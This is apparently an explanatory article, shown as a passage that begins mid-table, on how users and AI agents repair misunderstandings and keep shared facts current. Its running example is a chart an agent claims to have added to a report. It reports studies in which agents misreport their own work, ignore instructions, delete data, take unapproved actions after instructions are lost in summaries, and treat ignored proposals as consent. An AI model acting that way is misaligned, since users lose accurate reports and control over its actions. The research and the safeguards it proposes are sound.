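| The user | The agent | The user asks "Which report?" and the agent names the draft |
| The agent | The user | The agent writes that it is unsure what the file is called, and the user supplies the name |
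| The user | The user | The user writes, "You mean the draft" |

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) notes that people prefer to fix their own words and to do so early. Abbaschian cites research that found someone starting a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Because repair is so routine, an agent has no reason to treat "I don't see it yet" as an accusation.

"I don't see it yet" can start a repair, but it does not identify the source of the trouble. If the agent edited a duplicate, the source is the agent's own phrase "the report". If the agent charted sales by region, the source may be the user's original request for "a sales chart". Once she has seen how the agent understood her, she can explain that she meant sales by month. Analysts call this a third-position repair. If her copy is just half a minute old, neither of them has misunderstood anything.

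### Traum's grounding acts

Clark and Schaefer's two phases are hard to apply during a conversation. "Move the boxcar to Corning" may be a complete presentation, or the speaker may be about to add "and load it with oranges". Traum's *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation* (1994) therefore replaced the phases with acts that a system can identify one utterance at a time.

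The acts build a discourse unit, the stretch of dialogue in which one piece of content becomes common ground. One party initiates the unit and may continue it. Either party can acknowledge what the other said, repair it, ask the other for a repair or ask for an acknowledgement. A party can also cancel the unit. Zollo and Core's *Automatically Extracting Grounding Tags from BF Tags* gives the example "Never mind".

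Traum worked out seven states from recorded conversations about moving freight by train. In the table, the initiator is whoever opened the unit, and the responder is the other party.

| State | How a unit typically gets there | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody has said anything | The initiator presents something |
| 1 | The initiator has presented or repaired something | The responder acknowledges it |
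| 2 | The responder has asked for a repair | The initiator repairs |
| 3 | The responder has made a repair | The initiator acknowledges it |
| 4 | The initiator has asked for a repair | The responder repairs |
| Final | One party has acknowledged the other's content | A new unit |
| Dead | The content has been dropped | A new unit |

When the agent says "I've added the chart to the report", it opens a unit in state 1. In the model, the user's reply, "I don't see it yet", could be a request for repair, which moves the unit to state 2 and obliges the agent to make one. It could also be an acknowledgement, in which case the agent's unit is final and the user has opened her own by saying that she sees no chart. The second reading fits better, since she seems to have understood the claim.

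The table below shows how the exchange might continue if the agent had edited a duplicate. It leaves out the small units formed by the question and its answer.

| Step | Unit opened by the agent's report | Unit opened by the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that it has added the chart | 1 | Start |
| The user replies that she doesn't see it yet | Final | 1 |
| The agent acknowledges this and asks which file she has open | Final | Final |
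| She names a different file | Final | Final |
| The agent corrects its report: the chart is in the draft | 1 | Final |
| She writes, "Oh, I see" | Final | Final |

The agent's repair reopens a unit that had looked finished. Under the model, the report had counted as grounded for three steps, even though the two parties had different files in mind. Traum's states help an agent track who owes whom a response, but not whether the two agree about the world.

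### Pushback in 20,574 coding sessions

Logs of coding agent sessions are the best record of how users object to an agent's work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their logs public. It counts a breakdown, or "misalignment", only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back.

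GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted possible episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could take more than one form.

| Form | Share of episodes | What it could look like for the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38% | The agent changes page 14 after the user told it not to |
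| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27% | It charts regions instead of months |
| Misreporting its own work | 23% | It reports a chart that it never inserted |
| Faulty implementation | 18% | The chart shows the wrong totals |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 12% | It blames the user's program when the file is at fault |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10% | It redesigns the page |
| Malformed commands | 3% | It types a command that the program can't run |

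In a typical case of misreporting, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was finished. The agent confirmed all ten items, but the developer's next message was a database error about a missing column.

About 90% of the episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. The rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining cases.

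Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, in 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. These figures suggest that users notice most problems, but the method exaggerates this because mistakes the agent caught before the developer objected usually don't appear in the data.

The logs also can't show how often the developer was looking at an old page or the wrong copy. Tang and colleagues could not tell from the conversation what caused about half of the misreporting episodes. An agent that is told "I don't see it yet" often can't tell why from the conversation either.

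### Insisting and conceding

An agent can respond in four main ways.

| Reply | Example | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | "The chart is there. I checked." | The chart is in the right file and will soon reach her | She keeps searching, and a real mistake stays hidden |
| Repeat the action | "I've added it again." | The click missed, or someone restored an old version | The file ends up with two charts |
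| Concede failure | "Sorry, that failed. I'll undo my changes and start over." | The action did fail | The agent undoes correct work |
| Diagnose | "The chart is in the draft. Which file do you have open?" | In any of the nine cases | It costs the user a little time |

A session in Tang and colleagues' collection shows how an agent can waste a user's time by insisting it is right. A developer pasted in build errors that named particular source files. The agent replied that those files "don't exist in your current project" and suspected outdated settings at the hosting service. The developer spent time on cache-clearing and placeholder files, ran the build again and got errors about the same files.

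Training a model to give in more easily is not a remedy, because it would also give up more correct answers. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models thousands of maths problems, then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" or a variation. On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept 99% of its correct answers but also about 72% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70% of its wrong answers but kept only 57 to 69% of its correct ones. Stronger models have since replaced both, but the trade-off remains. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) makes the general point that a model that concedes less rejects more valid corrections as well as more false ones, so researchers need to judge the two rates together.

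Conceding is most harmful when the agent then acts on the concession. For *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct and a later message wrongly blames that work for a problem. In one, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The agent's files support the existing setup, but the deciding evidence is on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent can't see. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

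Fourteen models damaged correct work, at rates from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax-M2.7). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of runs. In a certificate task, it acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate but still deleted the working certificate's binding, which took down the site's secure connection.

In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before it undid any verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%.

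Many of these tasks pressure the agent with authority or urgency, while "I don't see it yet" blames nobody, so the percentages probably overstate the danger for the chart. But in both cases the agent can't check the deciding fact, which is on the user's screen or the provider's dashboard. Agents do much better when they can check a user's claim with their own tools. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models usually opened the records in question and never acted on a false claim.

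### Repeating the action

Inserting the chart again creates a second one in seven of the nine cases. If the agent has been editing a duplicate file, both charts are in the wrong place. If the user's program can't draw the chart, the user sees two blank spaces. Trying again helps only if the click missed or a colleague restored an old version, and in the second case the colleague may have wanted the chart removed.

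Rereading the file before retrying prevents most duplicates, but not all. Suppose the agent sends a command to insert a chart and the connection stalls. After 30 seconds, the agent stops waiting, reads the file and finds no chart. It sends the command again, and a chart appears. A minute later, the original command arrives and adds a second chart.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle missing confirmations on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. When a service had carried out a command and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had already happened before retrying. When the command was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs that produced duplicates.

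Li also proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a command can be in transit. Until a late command arrives, every check gives the same result as if the command had been lost. An agent that eventually retries lost commands will therefore also retry one that is late enough, producing a duplicate, while an agent that never retries leaves lost commands undone. In a test where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

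A better solution is to make the command safe to repeat. Computer scientists call an operation $f$ idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

$$f(f(x)) = f(x)$$

"Add a chart to page 14" is not idempotent. "Make sure that page 14 has exactly one chart named sales-by-month" is.

If a service offers only commands of the first kind, it can accept an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with the command. The service carries out the command at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li allowed keys on every command that needed one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

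The key determines whether a retry adds another chart. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a block of time. If the blocks last five minutes and the user complains after ten, a retry gets a new key and the service adds a second chart. If a colleague deleted the chart and the user wants it back, a retry with the old key adds nothing, because the service recognises the key and reports success.

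### An ordered diagnosis

The agent should start with the check that takes the user the least effort and gives the agent the most information. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) derives a rule for a device with exactly one faulty component: test the components in decreasing order of $p/c$, where $p$ is the probability that a component is faulty and $c$ is the cost of testing it.

The reason is easy to see for two neighbouring tests, $i$ and $j$. Let $r$ be the chance that no earlier test has found the fault. Doing $i$ first has an expected cost of $rc_i + (r - p_i)c_j$, because $j$ is needed only if $i$ finds nothing. Doing $j$ first costs $rc_j + (r - p_j)c_i$. The first sum is smaller when

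$$\frac{p_i}{c_i} > \frac{p_j}{c_j}$$

For the chart, one test can identify several causes, so $p$ is their combined chance. The percentages and times below are invented.

| Test | Causes it identifies | Chance | The user's time | Chance per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reopens the saved report | Missed click, restored version | 13% | None | Free |
| 2. "Which file and page do you have open?" | Duplicate file, window at page 1 | 35% | 15 seconds | 2.3 points |
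| 3. "What is directly under the heading 'Revenue'?" | White space, wrong kind of chart, chart not noticed | 20% | 15 seconds | 1.3 points |
| 4. "Could you reload the report?" | Late update | 25% | 25 seconds | 1 point |

If nothing has turned up after the fourth test, she can open only the published version, which accounts for the remaining 7% of cases. The tests take her an average of 29 seconds in this order, compared with 37 when the three requests are reversed. The order also makes sense because asking about a heading is of little use until both parties know they have the same file open. If the application already reports the file and page, the agent can skip the second test.

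Suppose the user's program cannot draw the chart. The agent reopens the file, finds the chart and writes, "I've just reopened quarterly-report-draft and the chart is saved on page 14, but it may not be showing on your screen. Which file and page do you have open?" She answers, "The draft, page 14." The agent asks what is directly under the heading "Revenue", and she writes, "Just a big white gap."

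"The chart should be in that gap," the agent replies, "but your program doesn't seem able to draw it. Shall I replace it with a picture?" She agrees. The agent makes the change, checks the saved file and tells her she should now see three blue bars. "Got it," she writes.

The rule assumes a single cause, but there can be several at once. The agent should therefore keep going through the tests until the user confirms that she sees the chart.

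She may also offer a theory, such as "I think it didn't save." What she sees is good evidence, but her explanation is a guess. *XYEval* (2026) tests agents with users who make plausible but misleading suggestions about the cause of a problem, and its subtitle, "Agents say yes to bad advice", summarizes the result. The agent can check the save first, since this requires nothing from her, but it should not save the report again just because she thinks the save failed.

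### When the user is right

If the agent reopens the report and finds no chart, it should plainly admit that the user is right. After a missed click, it could write: "You're right, the chart isn't in the report. My click missed the Insert button, and I told you it was done without checking. I've inserted it now, and I can see it on page 14 of the saved file." It should also correct any text it wrote about the missing chart.

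If the version history shows that a colleague restored yesterday's report, the agent's message was true when it wrote it, but the user is right that the chart is missing now. The agent should tell her what happened and ask before putting the chart back, because the colleague may have removed it on purpose.

The user can also be right when the chart exists, if the agent added it to a duplicate of the report she meant. "It's there, I checked" would then be a poor answer. The agent should admit that it chose the wrong file and offer to move the chart. If it only adds a copy to the right file, the chart left behind may confuse the next person who opens the duplicate.

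### Who does the work of repair

Users often struggle to say more than that something is still wrong. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 published accounts by people who had tried to correct an AI system's output, most of them while building software. In one stretch of his complete published log, a development manager sent nine messages about a list selection that kept disappearing. Seven briefly reported that it still didn't work, one described exactly when the fault occurred, and the last confirmed that it was fixed. Only the detailed message gave the system new information, though Sato does not credit it with the solution, which came three turns later.

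Sato distinguishes messages by whether they contain a checkable condition, which anyone could use to judge the next attempt without asking the user again. A sketch of a page layout and a prompt that asked for a test along with the fix both contained one, and in both cases the system's next output met it. Neither a picture of a game board nor a pasted error message contained such a condition, and neither led to a repair. The medium made no difference, since each pair included one picture and one text.

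"I don't see it yet" doesn't tell the agent what the user expected to see, where they looked, or what they saw instead. The agent could check a more specific report, such as "There should be a chart under 'Revenue' on page 14 of the draft, and I see a white gap." Few users will write that unprompted, but the agent can get the same information by asking two short questions.

People can also be unable to use good advice. One woman with no programming knowledge asked developer friends to review her application. She could pass on their suggestion to use descriptive class names, but a comment that the styling was "inlined" left her unsure what was wrong or where. Similarly, a user can act on "Press the reload button at the top left" without having to work out what to do, as they would with "Your client may be out of sync." Sato found only two clear cases of this kind, both in people's own recollections,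 and coded nearly all the stories alone while knowing how each one ended.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers. One is that an agent and its user should share the work of recovering from a breakdown. It makes sense to divide that work by what each can observe. The agent can reread files, search its own log and work out which question to ask next, but only the user can look at her screen.

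The agent may have to take the lead, because users may ask less and less, as they did in the puzzle study with GPT-4.1. A user who has written "still not there" three times has probably run out of ways to describe the problem. A fourth request for "more details" is unlikely to help her, but she can still read out the name of the file if the agent asks for it.

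## Keeping the shared picture current in long and shared tasks

When the user writes "Got it," she and the agent agree that the chart is on page 14 of the report as it is at that moment. In a task that lasts for hours, that agreement can go out of date without either of them noticing.

### How agreement expires

| What happens | Example | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| The user edits | She moves the chart to page 15 | The user |
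| Another person or program writes | The sales database corrects the June figure | Possibly neither |
| The agent works unattended | It replaces the chart while she is in a meeting | The agent |
| Software summarises the conversation | The summary omits her instruction to leave page 3 alone | The user remembers the instruction, the agent doesn't |

In the first three cases, the data has changed and somebody's picture of it is out of date. Rereading the file or database will reveal the change. In the fourth case, the report hasn't changed, but the agent has lost part of what it and the user agreed. Rereading the report doesn't help, because the instruction was never in it.

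An observation can also become outdated in the seconds before the agent acts on it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but a change on the screen has since made it invalid.

An agent that has been thinking for a minute should look again before it acts, because a newer observation can prevent errors even if the agent responds no faster. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested clicks on a moving balloon and kept the agent's response time the same throughout. At the higher speeds, clicks aimed with the agent's first observation always missed, while clicks aimed with its latest observation always hit.

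For files, ordinary software can do this check. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, stores a hash (a short code that changes when the contents do) of each file the agent reads. If someone has changed the file since, the agent's next attempt to edit it returns an error, and the agent has to read the file again. The check doesn't cover messages, so an agent that mentions "the chart on page 14" after the file has changed gets no error.

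### What summaries lose

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches this limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarize the session so far, then continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

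In wider tests of mostly small models, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of session. Keeping the instructions in a separate list, which software attached to every summary, preserved over 90% of them.

Larger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. One benchmark began with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. In logs of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

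Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress from the files it has written, but such rules exist only in the conversation. Compacting the conversation earlier made no measurable difference to the scores of the models with the largest context windows, so a benchmark that scores only the finished product can fail to detect that the rules were lost.

A summary prompt may leave out information a successor needs. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) covers progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and important data, but not who accepted each decision or when anyone last checked each fact. A summary that includes everything requested could therefore still list an agent's suggestion as a decision.

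A model can also misstate what happened earlier in a conversation in an ordinary reply. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* describes a user in a frustrating coding session who wrote that later "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but needed a quick way out today. The model answered "Got it" and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", turning a postponed commitment into something to avoid. In another session, the user asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model replied that "you've been sneaking" theory into it, although the two had written the document together.

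The paper then reports 40 sessions in which models from ten families were shown the first exchange. No model identified the reversal at first, although 16 answers found some other fault. As the questions became more specific, models found the two conflicting passages without being pointed to them in 11 sessions and after a direct pointer in 21. In the other eight, they did not find them. The test covers only one exchange, the author was both the user in it and the only rater, and several of the models are now old. But the example shows why such errors are hard to repair. A user who reads "Got it" has little reason to check what follows, and if the error enters a summary, the next session starts from it.

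### Proposals that become instructions

Memory that lasts for months raises the same problem on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues' tests of accepted and ignored proposals, in which no agent got more than 23% of pairs right, are part of a larger benchmark of 800 tests, made up of 160 scenarios in five versions each. In one scenario, an agent announces that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Months later, a coworker invites the user for drinks.

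| What happened earlier | What the agent should do now |
|---|---|
| The user accepted the policy in general | Accept the invitation |
| The user accepted it only for friends from painting class | Ask |
| The user ignored it and asked about grass stains | Ask |
| The user accepted it but later changed it to asking first | Ask |
| The agent never proposed it | Ask |

Agents also had trouble with limits on an agreement. On pairs with one request inside the limit and one outside it, the best combination got 43% right. In one case, the user had agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of four models also turned it on when asked to arrange a call with an editor named Priya.

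Even with the full conversation history, the four models got between 3% and 14% of the accepted-or-ignored pairs right. In one case, an agent had proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied by asking about the next Warriors game. All four models later sent a report without asking the user.

Chen and colleagues found that storing more of the agent's past proposals raised the rate of false common ground, the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out. The rate rose in all eight combinations of memory system and model they list, though in one by only a percentage point. In a scenario with a $95 non-refundable campsite deposit, three models asked before booking when they had only their ordinary memories, but all three booked when the proposal was added to those memories.

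Some errors arise when the memory system writes its notes. In one case, an agent suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked, "When does my passport expire?" The system recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks. In two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, between 86% and 100% of the proposals that users had ignored but that were saved in memory appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user.

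The models could often act correctly if they were told whether the user had accepted a proposal. DeepSeek-Flash with reasoning on got 7% of pairs right when given only the proposals, and 73% when also told which ones the user had accepted.

Chen and colleagues built the Grounding Layer to supply this information. After each session, a model updates a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, its status, its limits and the supporting dialogue. The agent has to check the ledger before taking an action with consequences, and a second check searches the original conversation. The share of correct pairs rose in all ten combinations tested, from 6–21% to 36–56%. Unauthorised actions fell from 22–57% of the relevant tests to 8–13%.

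Part of the gain comes from the checks themselves. Using one memory system, the researchers compared the Grounding Layer with a version that ran the same checks but kept no ledger. The ledger clearly helped DeepSeek-Flash but made no reliable difference for Qwen.

A yes-or-no status for each proposal is also too simple for real conversations. Of 395 proposals by assistants in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, users explicitly accepted 7%, ignored 24%, and responded to 41% by just moving the work forward. A user who answers a proposal to register her for in-person sessions with "Email me the schedule and the address" has probably agreed to this registration, but not to a rule for all future ones.

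The benchmark tests agreements, and none of its scenarios require the agent to work out what is on the user's screen. The results still suggest that an agent should store acceptance separately from content and should not treat silence as acceptance. The ledger would need more fields to cover a chart, because a chart can disappear without anyone withdrawing anything, while an agreement about invitations holds until somebody changes it.

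### A record for each shared fact

A record that covers both agreements and observations needs five fields:

- **Content:** one statement that someone could check, such as "the chart of monthly sales is on page 14 of quarterly-report-draft".
- **Source:** who observed or said it, and how, for example by reading the saved file.
- **Time:** when that happened, with the document's version if there is one.
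- **Acceptance:** whether the other party accepted it, with the exact words or action that showed this. "No answer" and "not told" are separate values from "yes" and "no".
- **Expiry:** what would make the entry out of date.

The agent can treat an entry as common ground if the other party has accepted it and none of the events listed in its expiry field have happened since. When an entry expires, the agent checks the fact again and resets the acceptance to "not told", because the other party accepted the old version.

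Software should record times and versions and watch for changes, since it can do so without a model's judgment. Storing the user's exact words avoids the risk that a model's paraphrase will reverse their meaning. The record needs only the facts that a later action depends on, so most facts can be left out.

Suppose the agent has from 10:10 until 12:10 to finish the quarterly report, and the user will be in a meeting for most of that time. At 10:20 the record contains four entries.

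| | Content | Source and time | Acceptance | Expires if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chart is on page 14 | Agent, saved file, 10:09 | User: "Got it", 10:10 | Someone edits the report |
| 2 | The agent will not change page 3 | User, message, 10:12 | Agent: yes, 10:12 | The user withdraws it |
| 3 | The agent will email the report to the client at noon | Agent, proposal, 10:14 | User: no answer | The user answers |
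| 4 | June sales were 430 | Agent, sales database, 10:18 | User: not told | The database changes |

The task then goes as follows.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:25 | The user leaves for her meeting | New entries start as "not told" |
| 10:50 | A colleague inserts a page near the beginning | Entry 1 expires. The agent finds the chart on page 15 and resets the acceptance |
| 11:15 | The context window is nearly full, so a fresh agent takes over with a summary and the record | The new agent has observed nothing itself, so it rechecks entries 1 and 4 before it uses them |
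| 11:40 | The June figure in the database changes to 450 | Entry 4 expires. The agent updates the chart but leaves the old figure on page 3 |
| 12:00 | The time for the email arrives | Entry 3 has no answer, so the agent does not send it |
| 12:05 | The user returns | The agent reports everything she has not been told |

The agent writes: "The chart is now on page 15 because someone added a page. June sales changed from 430 to 450, and I've updated the chart. Page 3 still has the old figure because you asked me not to change it. I haven't emailed the client because you didn't answer when I suggested it. Shall I correct page 3 and send the report?" She answers, "Yes to both."

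The handover at 11:15 was the riskiest moment, because an ordinary summary might have kept the plan to email the client but dropped the instruction about page 3. The new agent could then have rewritten that page and sent it to the client at noon, with nothing in the summary to show that this went against her wishes.

A colleague could also take over from the user. Her instructions might stay in force, but the colleague may not have seen what she has. Her "Got it" is no evidence that the colleague knows about the chart, so entry 1 goes back to "not told" for the colleague.

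### Designers and an agent on one canvas

Keeping a record is harder when both parties edit at once, because the agent has to work out who made each change. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, had ten professional designers build web pages with an agent in Figma, a design program with a shared canvas. The designers could watch each element appear as the agent worked, and most wanted to join in. One said, "I wanted to just jump in and show it rather than explain this verbally."

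After each step, the agent compared the canvas with its earlier state, but it could not tell the designers' changes from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed their edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked, and instead saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Some had been reluctant to intervene from the start because, from their experience with other agents, they expected a change partway through to derail the work.

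The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, with three new parts. One detects what the user changed while the agent was idle. Another separates the user's actions from the agent's while both are working. The third revises the agent's plan only if the user's actions conflict with it or point in a new direction.

Twelve other designers used Cleo on two tasks, then reviewed recordings of their work with the researchers on a second day. The sessions contained 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour.

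| What the designer did while Cleo worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70% |
| Left Cleo alone and did something else | 69% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 34% |
| Gave new spoken instructions | 27% |
| Stopped Cleo | 7% |

Besides correcting mistakes, some designers who worked at the same time as Cleo copied a half-finished element and developed it elsewhere. Some completed a task that Cleo had not reached yet, and others changed one element to show what they wanted. In 15% of turns, a designer stepped in to see or use a result sooner.

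These figures describe what designers did with an agent that tracked their edits. Son and colleagues did not compare Cleo with the first agent under the same conditions, and the two studies had different participants and tasks, so the figures cannot show how many misreadings the new parts prevented.

An agent may know who made an edit but not what the edit means. If the user recolours one bar in the chart, she may want only that bar changed, or she may be showing the agent how all the charts should look. If she inserts the next chart herself, the agent should remove that task from its plan so that it doesn't add the same chart again.

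A program can also prevent simultaneous edits. In *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a video editor for people and agents, only the agent can save changes while it is working. The user can edit once the agent finishes or pauses, but if she edits during a pause, the agent cannot resume that run. Everyone's changes go into one history, and either side can undo them. Locking out the user prevents the confusion seen in Figma, but it also prevents much of what Cleo's users did in a third of their turns. A lock makes sense for a short, delicate change, but the user will probably want to keep typing during an hour's work on a report.

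### Five demands of real computers

Benchmarks seldom test any of this. They usually give the agent a prepared computer and one instruction, with nobody else at the keyboard. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open-source project at Alibaba, lists five demands that become important on a user's own machine.

| Demand | For the quarterly report | How OpenGCUA responds |
|---|---|---|
| The user and agent share control | She is typing while the agent works | It prefers methods that leave her pointer and active window alone, and coordinates with her before taking over |
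| The screen keeps changing | A window covers the report while the agent is thinking | It tracks which version of the screen each element came from |
| Requests change during the task | She adds, "Use last year's colours" | It keeps its progress and can ask her questions |
| The agent must specify what it is looking at | The report is in a background tab | It ties each observation and action to a particular window or tab |
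| The computer is already in use | Three files have nearly the same name | It can ask her which one she means |

The first demand covers the problem from the designers' canvas, since Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent must not assume its own actions caused every change. They also concede that tying an action to a window does not guarantee that the window will stay the same until the action arrives.

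They tried several models on four tasks on real Macs, including filling in a PDF form and comparing hotels. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max completed three each, and two smaller models completed two each. Four tasks are too few to rank the models, but one recording illustrates the fourth demand. The task concerned an Amazon page in the background, but Qwen3.8-Max first captured the page in front, which belonged to another shop. An agent that makes this mistake is looking at what the user sees instead of what the task requires.

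### The Task Virtual Machine

A record is more useful if the user can read and correct it. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built such a record, the Task Virtual Machine (TaskVM). In one of their examples, a user wants to postpone a briefing by a day, which means the agent must change the calendar entry and the announcement to the team but must leave a flight booking unchanged.

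TaskVM displays three values for each item beside the live application: what the user wants, what must stay the same and what the screen currently shows. She can edit the first two. The agent turns her edits into clicks and keystrokes, and a separate model checks fresh screenshots. The task counts as done only if

$$(S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \land (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserve}})$$

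where $\models$ means "satisfies". The second condition, which covers what must stay the same, gives a fixed place to the kind of instruction that summaries tend to lose.

If a colleague changes something in the meantime, TaskVM marks a conflict and lets the user decide. It also numbers each period between her revisions. When she changes the goal, the number goes up, and the system discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old goal. For undoing, it separates actions it can reverse from those it can only compensate for, such as a mistaken message that needs a correction, and those that are final.

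In an automatic test with GPT-5.6 Sol, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks. Without TaskVM, the same model did so in 18 tasks when acting directly and 17 when planning first. The difference is small, and TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

In a user study, 37 people supervised an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat. The researchers replayed the same recorded agent behaviour in both, so differences in ratings reflect the interface.

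| Measure | Chat | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control over correcting the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Trust in the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| People who rolled back a change | 2 | 11 |
| Median time to intervene | 66 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Interventions with the right final result | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Mean confidence in answers about the applications' state | 71% | 70% |
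| Sets of such questions answered entirely correctly | 9 of 20 | 12 of 21 |

The gains in control and trust were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not, and there were too few question sets to show that people understood the state better. Participants trusted the agent more with TaskVM even though the agent behaved identically. That added trust is good only if the interface also helps them notice when the agent is wrong.

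Interventions succeeded equally often with TaskVM and with the chat, but this result is hard to interpret. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface had been independent of success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but it is so regular that something in the study's design, such as how tasks were assigned, seems a likelier cause.

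Fourteen participants came back to try TaskVM with a live model on tasks of their own. One added an instruction halfway through a task, to ask a colleague about overtime, and the agent did this after finishing the original task. Two wanted the system to set restore points automatically where failure was likely. These volunteers had liked TaskVM more than the other participants had, so their low workload ratings are weak evidence about people in general.

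The observed values come from screenshots, so TaskVM can miss a notice that disappears in under a second. A booking page may also show a new date before the airline has processed the change. The values describe the copy of the report that TaskVM has open, so a user who opens an older copy on her phone may not see the chart even if every value in the record is correct.
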